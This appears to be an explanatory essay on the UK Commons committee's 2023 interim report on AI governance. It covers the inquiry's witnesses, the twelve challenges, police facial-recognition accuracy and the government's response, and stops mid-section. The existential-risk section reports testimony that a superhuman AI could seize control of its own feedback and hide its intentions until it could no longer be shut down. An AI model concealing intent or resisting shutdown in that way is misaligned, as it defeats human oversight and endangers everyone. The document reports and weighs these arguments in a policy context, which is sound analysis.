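# The Commons committee's 2023 interim report on the governance of artificial intelligence

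## How the report was made and what it contains

*The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023) is an interim report by the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, a cross-party group of British MPs chaired by the Conservative Greg Clark. The committee published it on 31 August 2023, nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and two months before the UK hosted an international summit on AI safety. The report has 124 numbered paragraphs, in which the MPs named twelve challenges that any system of AI governance must meet and called for a short AI Bill (a draft law) that autumn. It was part of a longer inquiry that ran from 20 October 2022 to 28 May 2024, according to UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* page.

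### The committee and its chair

A select committee examines a government department and makes recommendations, which the government need not follow. According to UK Parliament's *Select Committees* guide, a departmental committee has up to 11 members, who cannot be ministers or others on the government payroll. Committees choose their own subjects, gather written and oral evidence and report to the Commons, and the government then usually has 60 days to reply. They can summon witnesses, but according to the Institute for Government's *Select committees* explainer, they cannot compel ministers to attend and have no accepted way of enforcing a summons on anyone else. Their influence depends on publicity and cross-party agreement, so chairs usually try to win every member's support for a report.

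Clark was a former Conservative minister who went on to criticise his own party's AI policy. He had been MP for Tunbridge Wells since 2005, and the UK government's biography, *The Rt Hon Greg Clark*, lists him as science minister in 2014–15, Communities Secretary in 2015–16 and Business Secretary from 2016 to 2019. He first chaired the committee from January 2020 to July 2022, when he left to rejoin the cabinet briefly at the end of Boris Johnson's premiership. He returned as chair on 11 October 2022. Times Higher Education reported that he was the only nominee for the post, which was open only to Conservative MPs.

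Five more Conservatives sat with him: Aaron Bell, Chris Clarkson, Tracey Crouch, Katherine Fletcher and Stephen Metcalfe. Labour had four members (Dawn Butler, Rebecca Long-Bailey, Graham Stringer and Christian Wakeford) and the Scottish National Party had one, Carol Monaghan. Metcalfe co-chaired an all-party parliamentary group on AI, an interest he declared at one of the hearings. The committee was called the Science and Technology Committee when the inquiry began, and later took the name of the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

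### The inquiry

The committee announced its inquiry on 20 October 2022. UKAuthority reported that month that the MPs planned to examine biased algorithms in the public and private sectors, the lack of transparency about how organisations use AI, and how people can challenge automated decisions. They also planned to examine a government white paper, a formal statement of policy, which they expected before the end of the year.

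The deadline for written evidence was 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release, and the white paper did not appear until 29 March 2023. Most of the 100 or so written submissions therefore probably predate both. The committee also took oral evidence from 24 people over six days.

| Evidence day, 2023 | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| 25 January | Michael Osborne and Michael Cohen, machine-learning researchers at Oxford; techUK, a trade body; Jiva.ai, a medical AI firm |
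| 22 February | Google; Microsoft UK; BT Group; the computer scientists Wendy Hall (Southampton) and Nigel Shadbolt (Oxford) |
| 8 March | Exscientia, a drug-discovery company; Delmiro Fernandez-Reyes (University College London) and Mihaela van der Schaar (Cambridge), who work on AI in medicine |
| 29 March | Rose Luckin, a professor of education at University College London; No More Marking, an education software firm; the International Baccalaureate; a London science teacher |
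| 10 May | UK Music; Equity, the performers' union; the law firm DLA Piper; Hayleigh Bosher, an intellectual property lawyer at Brunel University |
| 24 May | The Metropolitan Police; the National Physical Laboratory; the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute; Marion Oswald of the Alan Turing Institute and Northumbria University |

Nine of the 24 witnesses were university researchers. Among the companies building the largest models, Google and Microsoft sent executives to answer questions. DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, submitted only written evidence, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears in the lists of witnesses and written evidence.

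The committee questioned technology companies on 22 February, with Bell chairing in Clark's place. Bell asked Hugh Milward of Microsoft about political bias in ChatGPT's answers, and, according to the Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), Milward replied that he would regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Jen Gennai of Google described how staff try to break products before release, testing them against each of the company's AI principles. Adrian Joseph of BT, who also sat on the government's AI Council, agreed that the big companies were in an "arms race" and urged national investment in large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

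No minister or regulator gave oral evidence before the interim report, which is a real weakness in a report about a policy that relied on existing regulators. The heads of Ofcom (the communications regulator) and the Information Commissioner's Office (the data protection regulator) gave evidence afterwards, on 25 October 2023, and the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, did so on 13 December. The MPs had written evidence from the Information Commissioner's Office, four health bodies and two government departments. They also drew on what Sir Patrick Vallance, the former government chief scientific adviser, had told them at a separate session in May, and on Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's answers in July to the Liaison Committee, a group of select committee chairs.

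### Agreement in July, publication in August

Eight members met on 19 July 2023 to settle the text: Clark, Clarkson, Crouch, Fletcher and Metcalfe for the Conservatives, and Butler, Long-Bailey and Stringer for Labour. Bell, Wakeford and Monaghan are not listed as attending. The formal minutes cover the whole text in one line, "Paragraphs 1 to 124 read and agreed to", and record no amendments or votes. Five Conservative MPs therefore backed a call for legislation two weeks after Sunak told the Liaison Committee that the government could probably do much of the work without legislation.

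The report was published six weeks later, by which time it was slightly out of date. The committee welcomed a global summit on AI safety "in London", expected in November or December. On 24 August, the government had announced in *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November* that the summit would take place on 1–2 November at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre in Buckinghamshire.

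### The opening chapters

ChatGPT wrote the opening paragraph of Chapter 1, in response to a request for a 100-word introduction to a select committee report on AI governance. The paragraph consists of smooth generalities about a report that "delves into the multifaceted landscape of AI governance". The MPs disclosed its source in the next paragraph. They thought the text caught some of their themes, but also took it as evidence that AI was "not yet a perfect substitute for the way things are done now".

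In chapter 2 the committee explained what it meant by AI. It began with Alan Turing's 1950 question of whether machines can think, and the researchers who met at Dartmouth College in 1956 hoping to build machines that could use language, solve problems and "improve themselves". It then discussed foundation models, large general-purpose models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Osborne told the MPs that AI was still "very far from human-level intelligence", and van der Schaar contrasted the fixed rules of board games with the messy, shifting data of the National Health Service (NHS). But Osborne also described repeated cases of the technology "vastly exceeding" reasonable expectations, and Vallance said that the large generative models had surprised even people very close to the field.

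The MPs concluded that the speed of progress in AI had surprised well-informed observers, but that nobody should see AI as "a form of magic" or as something that produces "sentient machines" that can improve themselves or make decisions independently. They wrote that AI resembled other technologies, in that humans instruct a tool and use its output to inform or assist their own work.

That last conclusion went beyond the evidence in the chapter. The witnesses had talked about AI's limited understanding of the real world, and the committee took its examples of false answers and leaked private data from newspaper articles. The MPs cited no testimony in the chapter on whether a system could improve itself or act without step-by-step instruction. They also treated separate properties as one, since a system can make decisions on its own without being sentient. The government had been less categorical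 in its white paper four months earlier. It treated autonomy as one of AI's two defining characteristics and wrote that some systems can decide things "without the express intent or ongoing control of a human".

The description is now out of date on independent action. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, and that AI agents there could run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. The description is only partly accurate on self-improvement, because Anthropic was giving AI a growing share of AI development, though no system could yet design and build its own successor unaided.

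Chapter 3 covers benefits, mainly in medicine and education. Manish Patel of Jiva.ai described an algorithm that recognises possible prostate cancer in MRI scans, and argued that such tools could spare patients long waits for a diagnosis. Van der Schaar said that during the Covid-19 pandemic researchers had built tools to predict how many beds and ventilators hospitals would need, and she wanted the NHS to put such efficiency first. Osborne pointed to the letters and data that take up frontline staff's time. The MPs concluded that AI could help with diagnosis and, "perhaps more significantly", automate routine work to free time for medical judgement.

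The committee also called AI potentially transformational for medical research. Andrew Hopkins of Exscientia told members that his company used it to design drugs and match them to patients, and that the same analysis could find new uses for drugs that had failed in clinical trials.

The committee had more mixed views on AI in education. It expected AI to become "this generation of students' calculator or smartphone", but admitted that reliable data was hard to find. The science teacher Joel Kenyon was sure that his pupils used ChatGPT but could not say how many. Luckin saw promise in personalised tutoring for students who were falling behind. Daisy Christodoulou of No More Marking warned that if ChatGPT could write an essay at the 50th to 60th percentile, it was already good enough for at least half of students, and she doubted that assessed coursework could survive. The committee accepted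 that widespread use of AI raised questions about assessment, especially in subjects with a lot of coursework.

All of this rests on testimony, some of it from people with products to sell, and the committee gave no trial results or measurements of time saved. Its evidence supports saying only that most of these benefits could occur.

Chapter 4, the longest, contains the twelve challenges.

### The white paper and the closing chapters

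The policy that the committee was judging comes up in chapter 5. In *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), the government proposed five principles for every sector of the economy:

- *Safety, security and robustness*: AI systems should work securely and reliably throughout their life, with continual checks for new risks.
- *Appropriate transparency and explainability*: people should be able to find out when and why an organisation uses AI, and to understand its decisions to a degree that fits the risk.
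- *Fairness*: AI should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
- *Accountability and governance*: there should be effective oversight and clear lines of responsibility at each stage, from design to use.
- *Contestability and redress*: where appropriate, people should be able to challenge an AI decision that harms them or creates a material risk of harm.

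Existing regulators would interpret these principles in their own fields and issue guidance. The government reasoned that risk depends on how AI is used, and that the regulator for each field knows its risks best. For example, a chatbot answering queries for an online clothes shop does not need the same rules as a similar one used in medical diagnosis. Ministers rejected a single AI regulator because they thought it would cause confusion and probably conflict with the work of existing regulators.

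To coordinate the system, the government planned six central support functions, which it would run itself at first. Officials would monitor how well the framework was working, assess risks across the economy and watch for new developments. They would also inform businesses and the public, keep the UK's rules compatible with those of other countries, and support "sandboxes", in which firms try out new products with help from regulators.

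None of this had the force of new law. Donelan wrote in her foreword that legislating too early could place "undue burdens on businesses". The government expected to give regulators a legal duty to have "due regard" to the principles when parliamentary time allowed, but said it would drop the idea if monitoring showed the system working without one. The committee quoted the expectation without the condition, which made the government sound more committed to legislation than it was. The white paper also created no new rights or routes to redress, so the fifth principle would at first depend entirely on existing remedies.

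The MPs called the sectoral approach "a sensible starting point", since new regulatory bodies take time to set up, but warned that the policy already risked falling behind the technology. They also reported support from industry. Gennai had spoken in favour of "a principles-based approach", and Milward had said that principles that outlast changes in the technology would put the UK in a good position. Both spoke on 22 February, five weeks before the white paper came out, so they were endorsing a general idea without having seen the detailed plan.

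Chapter 6 compares the British approach with those of the European Union and the United States. The EU was negotiating an AI Act that would sort systems by level of risk and ban some. Milward called it "a model of how not to do it", and techUK's Katherine Holden thought it too centralised and inflexible. In the United States, the White House had published a non-binding "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022, and the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, was promising work on legislation.

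In the one-page chapter 7, the MPs wrote that nobody could un-invent AI and doubted that a pause in developing certain kinds of model was "deliverable". They took AI leaders' calls for regulation seriously, but noted that established firms sometimes use regulation to keep out newer competitors. They urged the government "to accelerate, not to pause" its work on governance, and continued their own inquiry.

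## The twelve challenges and the evidence behind them

The committee set out its twelve challenges in twelve pages, with a short statement of each and a few paragraphs of evidence. Some are harms, such as bias, loss of privacy, faked material and lost jobs. The entries on data and computing power concern the few organisations that hold most of both. Open source and explainability are policy dilemmas, and international coordination is needed to handle many of the other challenges. The MPs did not rank the twelve and left most of them unresolved. Their one formal conclusion was that the government should address each, though they conceded that the best responses were not always obvious yet.

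They wanted to avoid repeating the experience of social media, which spread for some 20 years before governments took serious steps against its harms. Their model of success was the UK's regulation of human embryology after the Warnock Report of 1984.

### Bias

The first challenge is that AI can introduce or perpetuate biases "that society finds unacceptable". The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee presented data as the first source of bias. Osborne said it was an illusion to think of data as neutral, and that a model trained on a biased dataset "will faithfully reproduce that bias". Joseph of BT also saw bias in the algorithms and their creators. Most of the MPs' examples came from written submissions. These examples included racial bias in insurance pricing and hiring tools that associate women's names with traditionally female roles.

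They left out a harder problem. According to the Science and Technology Committee's transcript of 25 January, Osborne also said that unbiased data would not be enough, because AI pursues the goals people state and not the goals they mean. He told the story of a dog in Paris in 1908 that was given a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine and then began pushing children in. Cohen added that a model may default to the simplest explanation of its data. If the data include few female chief executives, its output may reflect a rule that women do not do that job. A policy that only cleaned up datasets would not address either problem.

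### Privacy and police facial recognition

The second challenge is that AI can identify people and use their personal information in ways the public does not want. Nearly all the evidence concerns live facial recognition by London's Metropolitan Police. Cameras on a van film passers-by, and software from the company NEC compares each face with a watchlist. If the similarity score passes a set threshold, the system alerts an officer, who decides whether to stop the person. Lindsey Chiswick, the force's director of intelligence, said police draw up a new watchlist for each deployment, typically of 8,000 or 9,000 faces, and delete it afterwards. The system immediately deletes the faces of people who do not match.

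Chiswick reported six deployments so far in 2023, with four true alerts, no false ones and two arrests. That count is generous because it treats three vans at King Charles III's coronation as separate deployments, as the Science and Technology Committee's transcript of 24 May shows. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2023) lists only four dates.

At the hearing, Dawn Butler said that 81% of the people flagged by the technology were innocent, a figure Chiswick did not recognise. Big Brother Watch put it at 85%, or 150 false alerts out of 175 since 2016. The Met instead measured false alerts as a share of all faces scanned, and quoted a rate of 1 in 6,000. The two measures are compatible because hardly anyone in a crowd is on a watchlist. At Oxford Circus in February 2020, the cameras scanned 8,600 faces and produced eight alerts. Seven were false, which is about 88% of the alerts but less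 than 0.1% of the faces scanned.

The second measure matters more to someone the police stop. But the 85% figure comes mostly from old deployments. In Big Brother Watch's table, 147 of the 150 false alerts date from before 2022, and 95 come from one weekend at the Notting Hill Carnival. From January 2022 to the coronation, there were three false alerts and 16 that the Met recorded as true, though the group disputes some of those.

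The best evidence on bias came from the National Physical Laboratory, the government-funded measurement institute that the Met commissioned to test the software. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports a test in which volunteers walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. The laboratory then compared the footage with 178,000 other people's faces, a far larger list than police use, so that rare errors would show up. The table shows how many volunteers the software wrongly matched at each threshold, using the stricter of two face-detection settings.

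| Match threshold | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 (default) | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 8 | 22 | 3 |
| *Share of walks past the cameras* | *26%* | *29%* | *45%* |

At a threshold of 0.56, the excess of false matches among Black volunteers was statistically significant. At 0.60 there were too few errors to establish a difference, and Mansfield advised police to stay at 0.6 or above. At 0.60 the software also recognised Black women less often than everyone else, 83% of the time compared with 90%, a gap that fell just short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.051). The finding that the system is equitable at 0.6 therefore means that this test detected no statistically significant difference, though a larger test might.

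Big Brother Watch objected that the police choose the threshold. The committee quoted its statement that the Met had often gone below 0.6, and as low as 0.55, in 2017 and 2018, and that the Met's policy still seemed to let the setting vary. The earlier settings are weaker evidence than they seem, because the laboratory tested a newer version of the software and scores from the two versions may not be comparable, but the point about policy was sound. Mansfield told the MPs only that he believed the biased settings were outside those the Met had been using, and the committee did not report which threshold the Met used in 2023. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) gives the threshold as 0.64 by January 2026. However, the watchlists then held about 16,800 faces, and longer lists produce more false matches.

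In six deployments, the system found a few wanted people and raised no false alarms. These results cannot show that the system is fair, because there were no false alarms to compare between ethnic groups. They also do not show how many wanted people walked past unnoticed, or whether officers would have caught the two arrested people without the system. Graham Stringer asked for a comparison with ordinary policing, but Chiswick could give only a count of arrests. Butler asked for the ethnic make-up of the watchlists, and Chiswick said that the Met did not record it.

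Later figures cover far more people. Byline Times' *Revealed* (2023) reported 13 deployments that year by November, with about 248,000 faces scanned, 12 arrests and still no false alerts. According to BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, the Met later counted ten false alerts in more than three million scans, eight of them involving Black people. The Met said the imbalance was not statistically significant, but that depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If half were, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about one time in 18, and if a third were, about one time in 300.

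A good result for one product also does not apply to another. Mansfield's team found no errors when they used the NEC software to search for still photographs. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) found bias when it tested the Cognitec software that searches the Police National Database, and the Home Office acknowledged this bias in *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*. DIGIT reported that the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners thought the lack of any known harm was "more by luck than design".

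The MPs did not say whether police should use facial recognition at all. They also left out Osborne's remark in January that it "should just be outlawed", which he softened a moment later to something "we should consider banning". Although they discussed the subject under privacy, most of their evidence was about accuracy, and even a perfectly accurate system would scan everyone who walked past it.

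### Misrepresentation, data and computing power

The third challenge is that AI can generate material that deliberately misrepresents someone's behaviour, opinions or character. Paul Fleming, head of the performers' union Equity, described how someone could join still images of a politician into a video of a speech that never happened. The MPs worried about the use of such material in elections and against banks that identify telephone customers by voice. As evidence about elections, they quoted Steve Rolf of the University of Sussex on "algorithmic recommendations" that discourage wavering voters, but this does not fit the challenge because it concerns what a platform shows people, not faked content.

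Fourth, the most powerful AI needs very large datasets, which few organisations hold. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought this explained why certain developers were ahead, and proposed a law giving researchers access to big technology companies' data. Creative Commons, a non-profit that promotes free licences, wanted new open datasets. Hopkins said 40% of Exscientia's staff were laboratory biologists generating data. The committee used this example to show how much data matters, but the example also suggests that a specialised firm can generate its own data.

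The fifth challenge is the same problem with "compute", the processing power needed to build and run AI. Shadbolt warned that university researchers could fall behind private developers. The MPs noted the government's plans for public supercomputers and Sunak's announcement that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give early or priority access to their models for research and safety work. Early access helps people test models but not build them, and the arrangement did produce some testing. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the Lords in June 2026 that the government's AI Security Institute had examined Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release.

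Neither entry contains a view on how much concentration is too much. In PoliticsHome's *Government Urged To "Get On With" Regulating AI*, Clark said the government would have to decide whether it preferred a few big companies or many smaller ones, and promised a "steer" in the committee's final report.

### Black boxes and open source

The sixth challenge is that some AI models cannot explain their results. Citing a law firm's submission, the MPs wrote that the better a model performs, the less explainable it is likely to be. If so, a rule requiring explanations could lead to worse tools. Shadbolt called it "a counsel of despair" to assume that future systems must be black boxes, and Hopkins said that his company could trace its predictions back to the data. A group of Birmingham clinicians and researchers replied that much of medicine is already fairly opaque, and that a tool proven safe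 and effective should not have to be explainable. Their argument is persuasive where a trial can measure the outcome, but less so for a decision on parole or benefits, where the person affected has a claim to reasons. Cohen had suggested regulating the design of the algorithms that produce black-box models, without trying to read the models themselves, but the MPs did not mention this.

The seventh challenge was open source, on which the committee weighed transparency and innovation against the risk of misuse. Creative Commons said that open code lowers barriers to development. Van der Schaar wanted health authorities to encourage open platforms because outsiders can inspect them. On the risk of misuse, the MPs relied on OpenAI's published reasons for withholding details of its GPT-4 model, and on a press interview in which its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, said that causing great harm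 with such models would eventually be "quite easy". OpenAI also had a commercial motive, since its reasons included "the competitive landscape" as well as safety.

The MPs presented the choice as either requiring open code or allowing secrecy, although none of the witnesses they quoted had asked for a requirement. They also wrote only about code, but to run a large model, a user mainly needs its weights, the numbers that result from training.

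### From copyright to international coordination

The committee came closest to taking a side in its eighth challenge, copyright. It wrote that policy must establish the rights of people whose work goes into AI, and that "these rights must be enforced". Jamie Njoku-Goodwin of UK Music said that anyone using another person's work needs permission, and that he had no evidence of companies asking for licences to train AI. The government had proposed a copyright exception for text and data mining for any purpose, but withdrew it in February 2023 after the creative industries protested. A libraries' alliance regretted the withdrawal, but the committee quoted no AI developer on copyright.

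The Intellectual Property Office was working on a voluntary code of practice. The interim report, published on 31 August, still described a draft as due by the end of July. Clark explained the legal difficulty more clearly to reporters than the committee had in print. Computer Weekly's *MPs say UK at real risk of falling behind on AI regulation* reports him saying that the law on passing off one piece of music as your own was well established, but that there was little law on a composition drawing on hundreds of thousands of contributors.

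The ninth challenge is who should be liable when someone uses AI to do harm. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted obligations on developers, providers and users. DeepMind also favoured spreading responsibility, based on where harm was most likely to arise and who could practically comply. But the Trades Union Congress had pointed out that when several organisations shape a system, it is hard to tell which is responsible for discrimination. Victims still face that difficulty if liability is shared without a rule for dividing it.

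The tenth challenge is employment. Vallance thought AI's effect on jobs could be as big as the industrial revolution's, and Osborne expected AI to automate routine tasks "very quickly". Hugh Milward of Microsoft called AI a "co-pilot, not an autopilot". Fleming said that it was displacing some jobs but also offered performers new work. The MPs didn't estimate how many jobs were at risk, and the January hearing shows how little evidence there was. When Stephen Metcalfe asked for a case of AI replacing people outright, Cohen could only point to the combustion engine replacing horses. Osborne cited digital fashion models, but also recalled the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's failed 2016 forecast that radiologists would be out of work within six years.

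The eleventh challenge is that governance must be international. Osborne wanted countries to harmonise their principles because they face very similar problems. The MPs had also heard that the EU and the United States would probably set the standards in practice, whatever the UK preferred. A country acting alone can retrain its own workers, but it can do much less about a dangerous model that anyone abroad can download.

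### The existential challenge

The MPs wrote that some people see AI as a serious danger to human life, and that "if that is a possibility, governance needs to provide protections for national security". They took no position on whether those people are right, and their condition is easy to meet, since very little is impossible. They then turned from human life to national security, which usually means protecting a state from its enemies. An AI system that escaped human control would endanger every state, including the one that built it.

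The wording fits the risk of misuse better. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, and Richard Moulange of Cambridge described scenarios in which AI helped people develop new biological or chemical weapons, led to unintended escalation or undermined nuclear deterrence. According to CLTR's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry*, their submission also advised that more cross-cutting and anticipatory regulation might be necessary. The MPs used the scenarios in this passage but not the advice.

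Cohen gave the evidence that humans could lose control of AI, telling the committee that superhuman AI "could kill everyone". He compared rewarding AI for good behaviour to training a dog with treats. The dog obeys while that is the only way to get a treat, but it can help itself if it finds the treat cupboard. A bear would probably take the treats by force. He argued that an AI system capable of gaining power in the world would likewise do best by seizing control of its own feedback. It would then spend all the energy it could on keeping that control, leaving none for humans.

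Metcalfe thought this unrealistic and asked why people could not pull the plug. Cohen answered that a system much smarter than humans would avoid raising suspicion while people could still shut it down. His argument depends on whether training produces systems that seek the reward itself, and whether they become capable enough to take it. Cohen said that systems that only predict, or that imitate people, would not behave this way, so he proposed rules only for agents that make long-term plans using a learned model of the world. The MPs included neither the argument nor the proposal in their report, though the proposal was the most specific remedy they heard that day.

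The report did include the two researchers' hopes for a treaty. Osborne said that countries had regulated nuclear weapons fairly well for several decades, and might agree similar frameworks for AI if they came to see it as comparably dangerous. Cohen asked the MPs to imagine a button on Mars labelled "geopolitical dominance" that would in fact kill everyone if pressed. He said there would be no space race to reach it if everyone understood this.

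The reasoning holds if everyone is certain of the outcome. A government that thought the button would probably bring dominance but might kill everyone could still race, especially if it expected a rival to get there first. Osborne himself told the MPs that an AI arms race was already under way. The committee, citing a Vox article, acknowledged that establishing shared understanding and inspections would be a significant diplomatic and technical challenge.

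The passage names nine people with views on these dangers, and the MPs quoted four of them from newspapers and magazines. Ian Hogarth, the investor who chaired the government's Foundation Model Taskforce, had written in the Financial Times that "God-like AI" could bring about the "obsolescence or destruction of the human race". The MPs then wrote that Matt Clifford, a government adviser on AI, thought such a prospect would soon be realistic. But the Times quotation they used was about threats that "could kill many humans, not all humans" within two years, which is a different claim from Hogarth's. The MPs had no chance to clear this up before publishing, since Clifford first appears in the Science and Technology Committee's oral evidence on 8 November 2023.

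Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, also objected in the press that a focus on artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) crowds out "rational discussions about any other outcomes". Her objection does not address whether the danger is real. The committee's chapter covers eleven other challenges as well, which suggests that people can discuss this danger alongside other outcomes.

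The white paper had called existential risks "high impact but low probability". The MPs quoted this without asking how low the probability was, or what precautions even a small chance of human extinction would justify. The government's language has since changed. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a minister's answer from March 2026 that "many experts" took the possibility of losing control of advanced AI seriously.

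Clark took a much firmer position than his committee, which had agreed only a conditional sentence. He told PoliticsHome that "you can't say 'we'll worry about it in the long term'", and that the security services needed to act now. He supported this with Clifford's forecast, a single remark from an interview.

### How the challenges compare with the white paper's principles

Clark told reporters that the government's five principles were "at a higher level of abstraction" and that the challenges were "more concrete and more specific", according to Computer Weekly. The Independent's *Rishi Sunak warned of ‘12 risks of AI’* also quoted him calling the challenges "much more concrete". Comparing the two lists only partly supports his claim.

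| White paper principle | Closest challenges |
|---|---|
| Safety, security and robustness | Existential risk; misrepresentation, where it enables fraud |
| Transparency and explainability | Black box; open source |
| Fairness | Bias; privacy and copyright, as legal rights; access to data and compute, where concentration distorts markets |
| Accountability and governance | Liability |
| Contestability and redress | None |
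| No matching principle | Employment; international coordination |

The challenges cover more concrete subjects than the principles do, including music licensing and university supercomputers, which a regulator told to promote "fairness" might never think of. But the principles are often more specific about what anyone should do. Under the transparency principle, people should be able to find out when and why an organisation uses AI. The black box challenge describes a problem and a disagreement about it, but sets no such standard. The bias challenge does not define which biases are unacceptable, so it gives a police force no more help than the word "fairness" in choosing between thresholds of 0.56 and 0.64.

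It is surprising that none of the challenges matches redress, because how people can contest automated decisions was one of the questions the MPs had set themselves in October 2022. Butler raised a case of this kind in May. She said that in January 2022 police near Oxford Circus stopped someone after a false alert, and carried out further checks even after the person had shown identification.

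## What the report recommended and what the government did

The government agreed that all twelve challenges needed attention and later agreed to review its regulators' powers. It refused the committee's main request, to introduce an AI Bill in the autumn of 2023, and three years later the UK still has no such law.

The committee made nine recommendations, according to the law firm Wiggin's *Governance of AI Report*. The broadest was for the government to address each of the twelve challenges through domestic policy and international engagement. The MPs set no deadline and no test of success, so ministers could agree without committing to much, and they did so in their reply of 16 November 2023. Wiggin reports that ministers tied many of the challenges, including bias, liability and copyright, to foundation models and the most advanced AI. They pointed to the Bletchley summit and a new AI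 Safety Institute as part of their response. That framing did not cover the committee's best evidence of bias, which concerned police facial recognition, a narrow and older kind of system.

### Existing regulators and a gap analysis

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee accepted the government's reliance on existing regulators because it would save time and many of them were already working on AI. Four of them (for competition, data protection, communications and finance) were working together on it through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. But the committee added that resolving all twelve challenges "may require a more well-developed central coordinating function".

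These views are compatible. A biased hiring tool can raise questions of data protection, equality and employment law at once, and a foundation model can be used in dozens of industries while no industry's regulator oversees its developer. Katherine Holden of techUK had proposed formal structures for coordination, such as an expanded forum, but the MPs did not say who should coordinate or with what authority. In its white paper, the government had also left open whether an independent body would eventually oversee the central functions.

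Second, the committee asked for a gap analysis, a review of whether regulators had the money, skills and legal powers to apply the white paper's principles. Ministers had already conceded that some regulators had limited capacity and little access to AI expertise, and had promised to assess the main ones within six months. The MPs wanted the review to cover powers as well, since extra staff would not help a regulator that had no legal right to inspect an algorithm.

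The Ada Lovelace Institute had already done some of this work. In *Regulating AI in the UK*, published on 18 July 2023, the day before the MPs agreed their text, the institute judged the government's plans on coverage, capability and urgency. It found that large parts of the economy had no regulator, or only patchy oversight, to put the principles into practice. Its examples included recruitment, policing and the work of central government departments. The committee asked only about the UK's existing regulators, so the review it requested could miss fields that have none.

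The government agreed to a gap analysis in February 2024, when it published its plans following the white paper consultation. Clark welcomed the decision, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI regulatory gap analysis a welcome first step*. In the same plans, the government promised over £100 million for AI research and regulation, including £10 million to build regulators' expertise.

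The main regulators told the MPs that they were well placed to deal with AI, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. This is weak evidence, since few public bodies would tell Parliament that they were unfit for their job, and it makes an outside review more useful. But by May 2024 the committee acknowledged that a general election would delay any new powers the review showed to be necessary.

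### The case for a Bill

The committee wanted the government to announce a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the King's Speech of November 2023. The King's Speech opens each session of Parliament, a period of about a year, and lists the laws that the government plans to propose. The argument had four steps:

1. The government had already said in its white paper that it expected to give regulators a legal duty to have due regard to the five principles.
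2. The session starting in November would be the last before a general election.
3. After the election, Parliament was unlikely to pass a new law until late 2025, nearly three years after the white paper.
4. By then, other legislation "like the EU AI Act" could have become the de facto standard and be hard to displace.

The MPs called the government's conditional plan for a duty "that commitment", which it was not.

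As the committee had predicted, the 2023–24 session was the last before the general election. Rishi Sunak called the election for 4 July 2024, and the session ended in May after about six and a half months. That was a short time for legislation, though a Bill containing little more than the due regard duty might have passed.

The forecast that legislation would come in late 2025 proved too optimistic. Labour took office months before the latest possible election date, with a large majority and a stated intention to regulate the most powerful models, but by December 2026 it had still not introduced an AI Bill. A shortage of parliamentary time can explain why there was no law in 2024, but not why there was none in the next two years.

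The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a good precedent for the fear of a foreign standard, although the MPs did not cite it. The regulation took effect in 2018 and shaped privacy practice far beyond Europe, and the UK kept it in domestic law after Brexit. Companies selling in the EU have to follow the GDPR, and many find it cheaper to follow one set of rules everywhere. The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, also covers foreign companies that sell in the EU.

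But the Bill that the committee described would have done little to set a rival standard, which would have required rules for companies specific enough for other countries to adopt. A duty on British regulators to consider five broad principles gives foreign governments almost nothing to copy, and it does not relieve British exporters of any EU obligation. The MPs never said what else the Bill should contain, though they asked the government what work it had done on the possible contents.

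A better domestic argument for the due regard duty was that a regulator short of money will probably put its existing legal obligations ahead of principles it is free to ignore. The duty would at least have required every regulator to consider the principles and to be able to show that it had.

In paragraph 107, the committee formally asked the government to confirm whether it would introduce AI legislation "in the next Parliament". It clearly meant the next session, the term it used in the paragraph before, because the next Parliament would begin only after the general election and the MPs wanted the legislation introduced before then. The list of recommendations at the end repeats the mistake.

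### Sunak's alternative

Sunak told the Liaison Committee on 4 July 2023 that he thought legislation could wait. He wanted the government to get access to AI models and test their safety first, and thought it was too early to decide what guard rails should follow.

Government testing was a reasonable approach to the most advanced models, whose dangers nobody could specify well enough to write into law. But it did not address the argument for the due regard duty, because testing a chatbot does not make it clear to a job applicant which regulator will deal with an unfair hiring tool. Testing also relied on companies' consent, since the government had no legal power to demand access.

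The Foundation Model Taskforce was to do the testing. It had an initial £100 million, partly for trials of AI in public services. The government compared the taskforce to the one that had bought Covid-19 vaccines. The committee approved of this "agile approach" and asked for the full membership, the terms of reference and the first public-sector pilots. The government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023 and announced in November that it would become the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute.

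Sunak's approach left a lasting institute. In November 2026, the Labour prime minister, Andy Burnham, credited him with founding it and called it "a global asset", according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published by the Labour MP Byrne (2026).

### A pause, and the motives of AI companies

The committee doubted that a pause in AI development was achievable but gave no reasons. The best-known call for a pause was an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published in March 2023.

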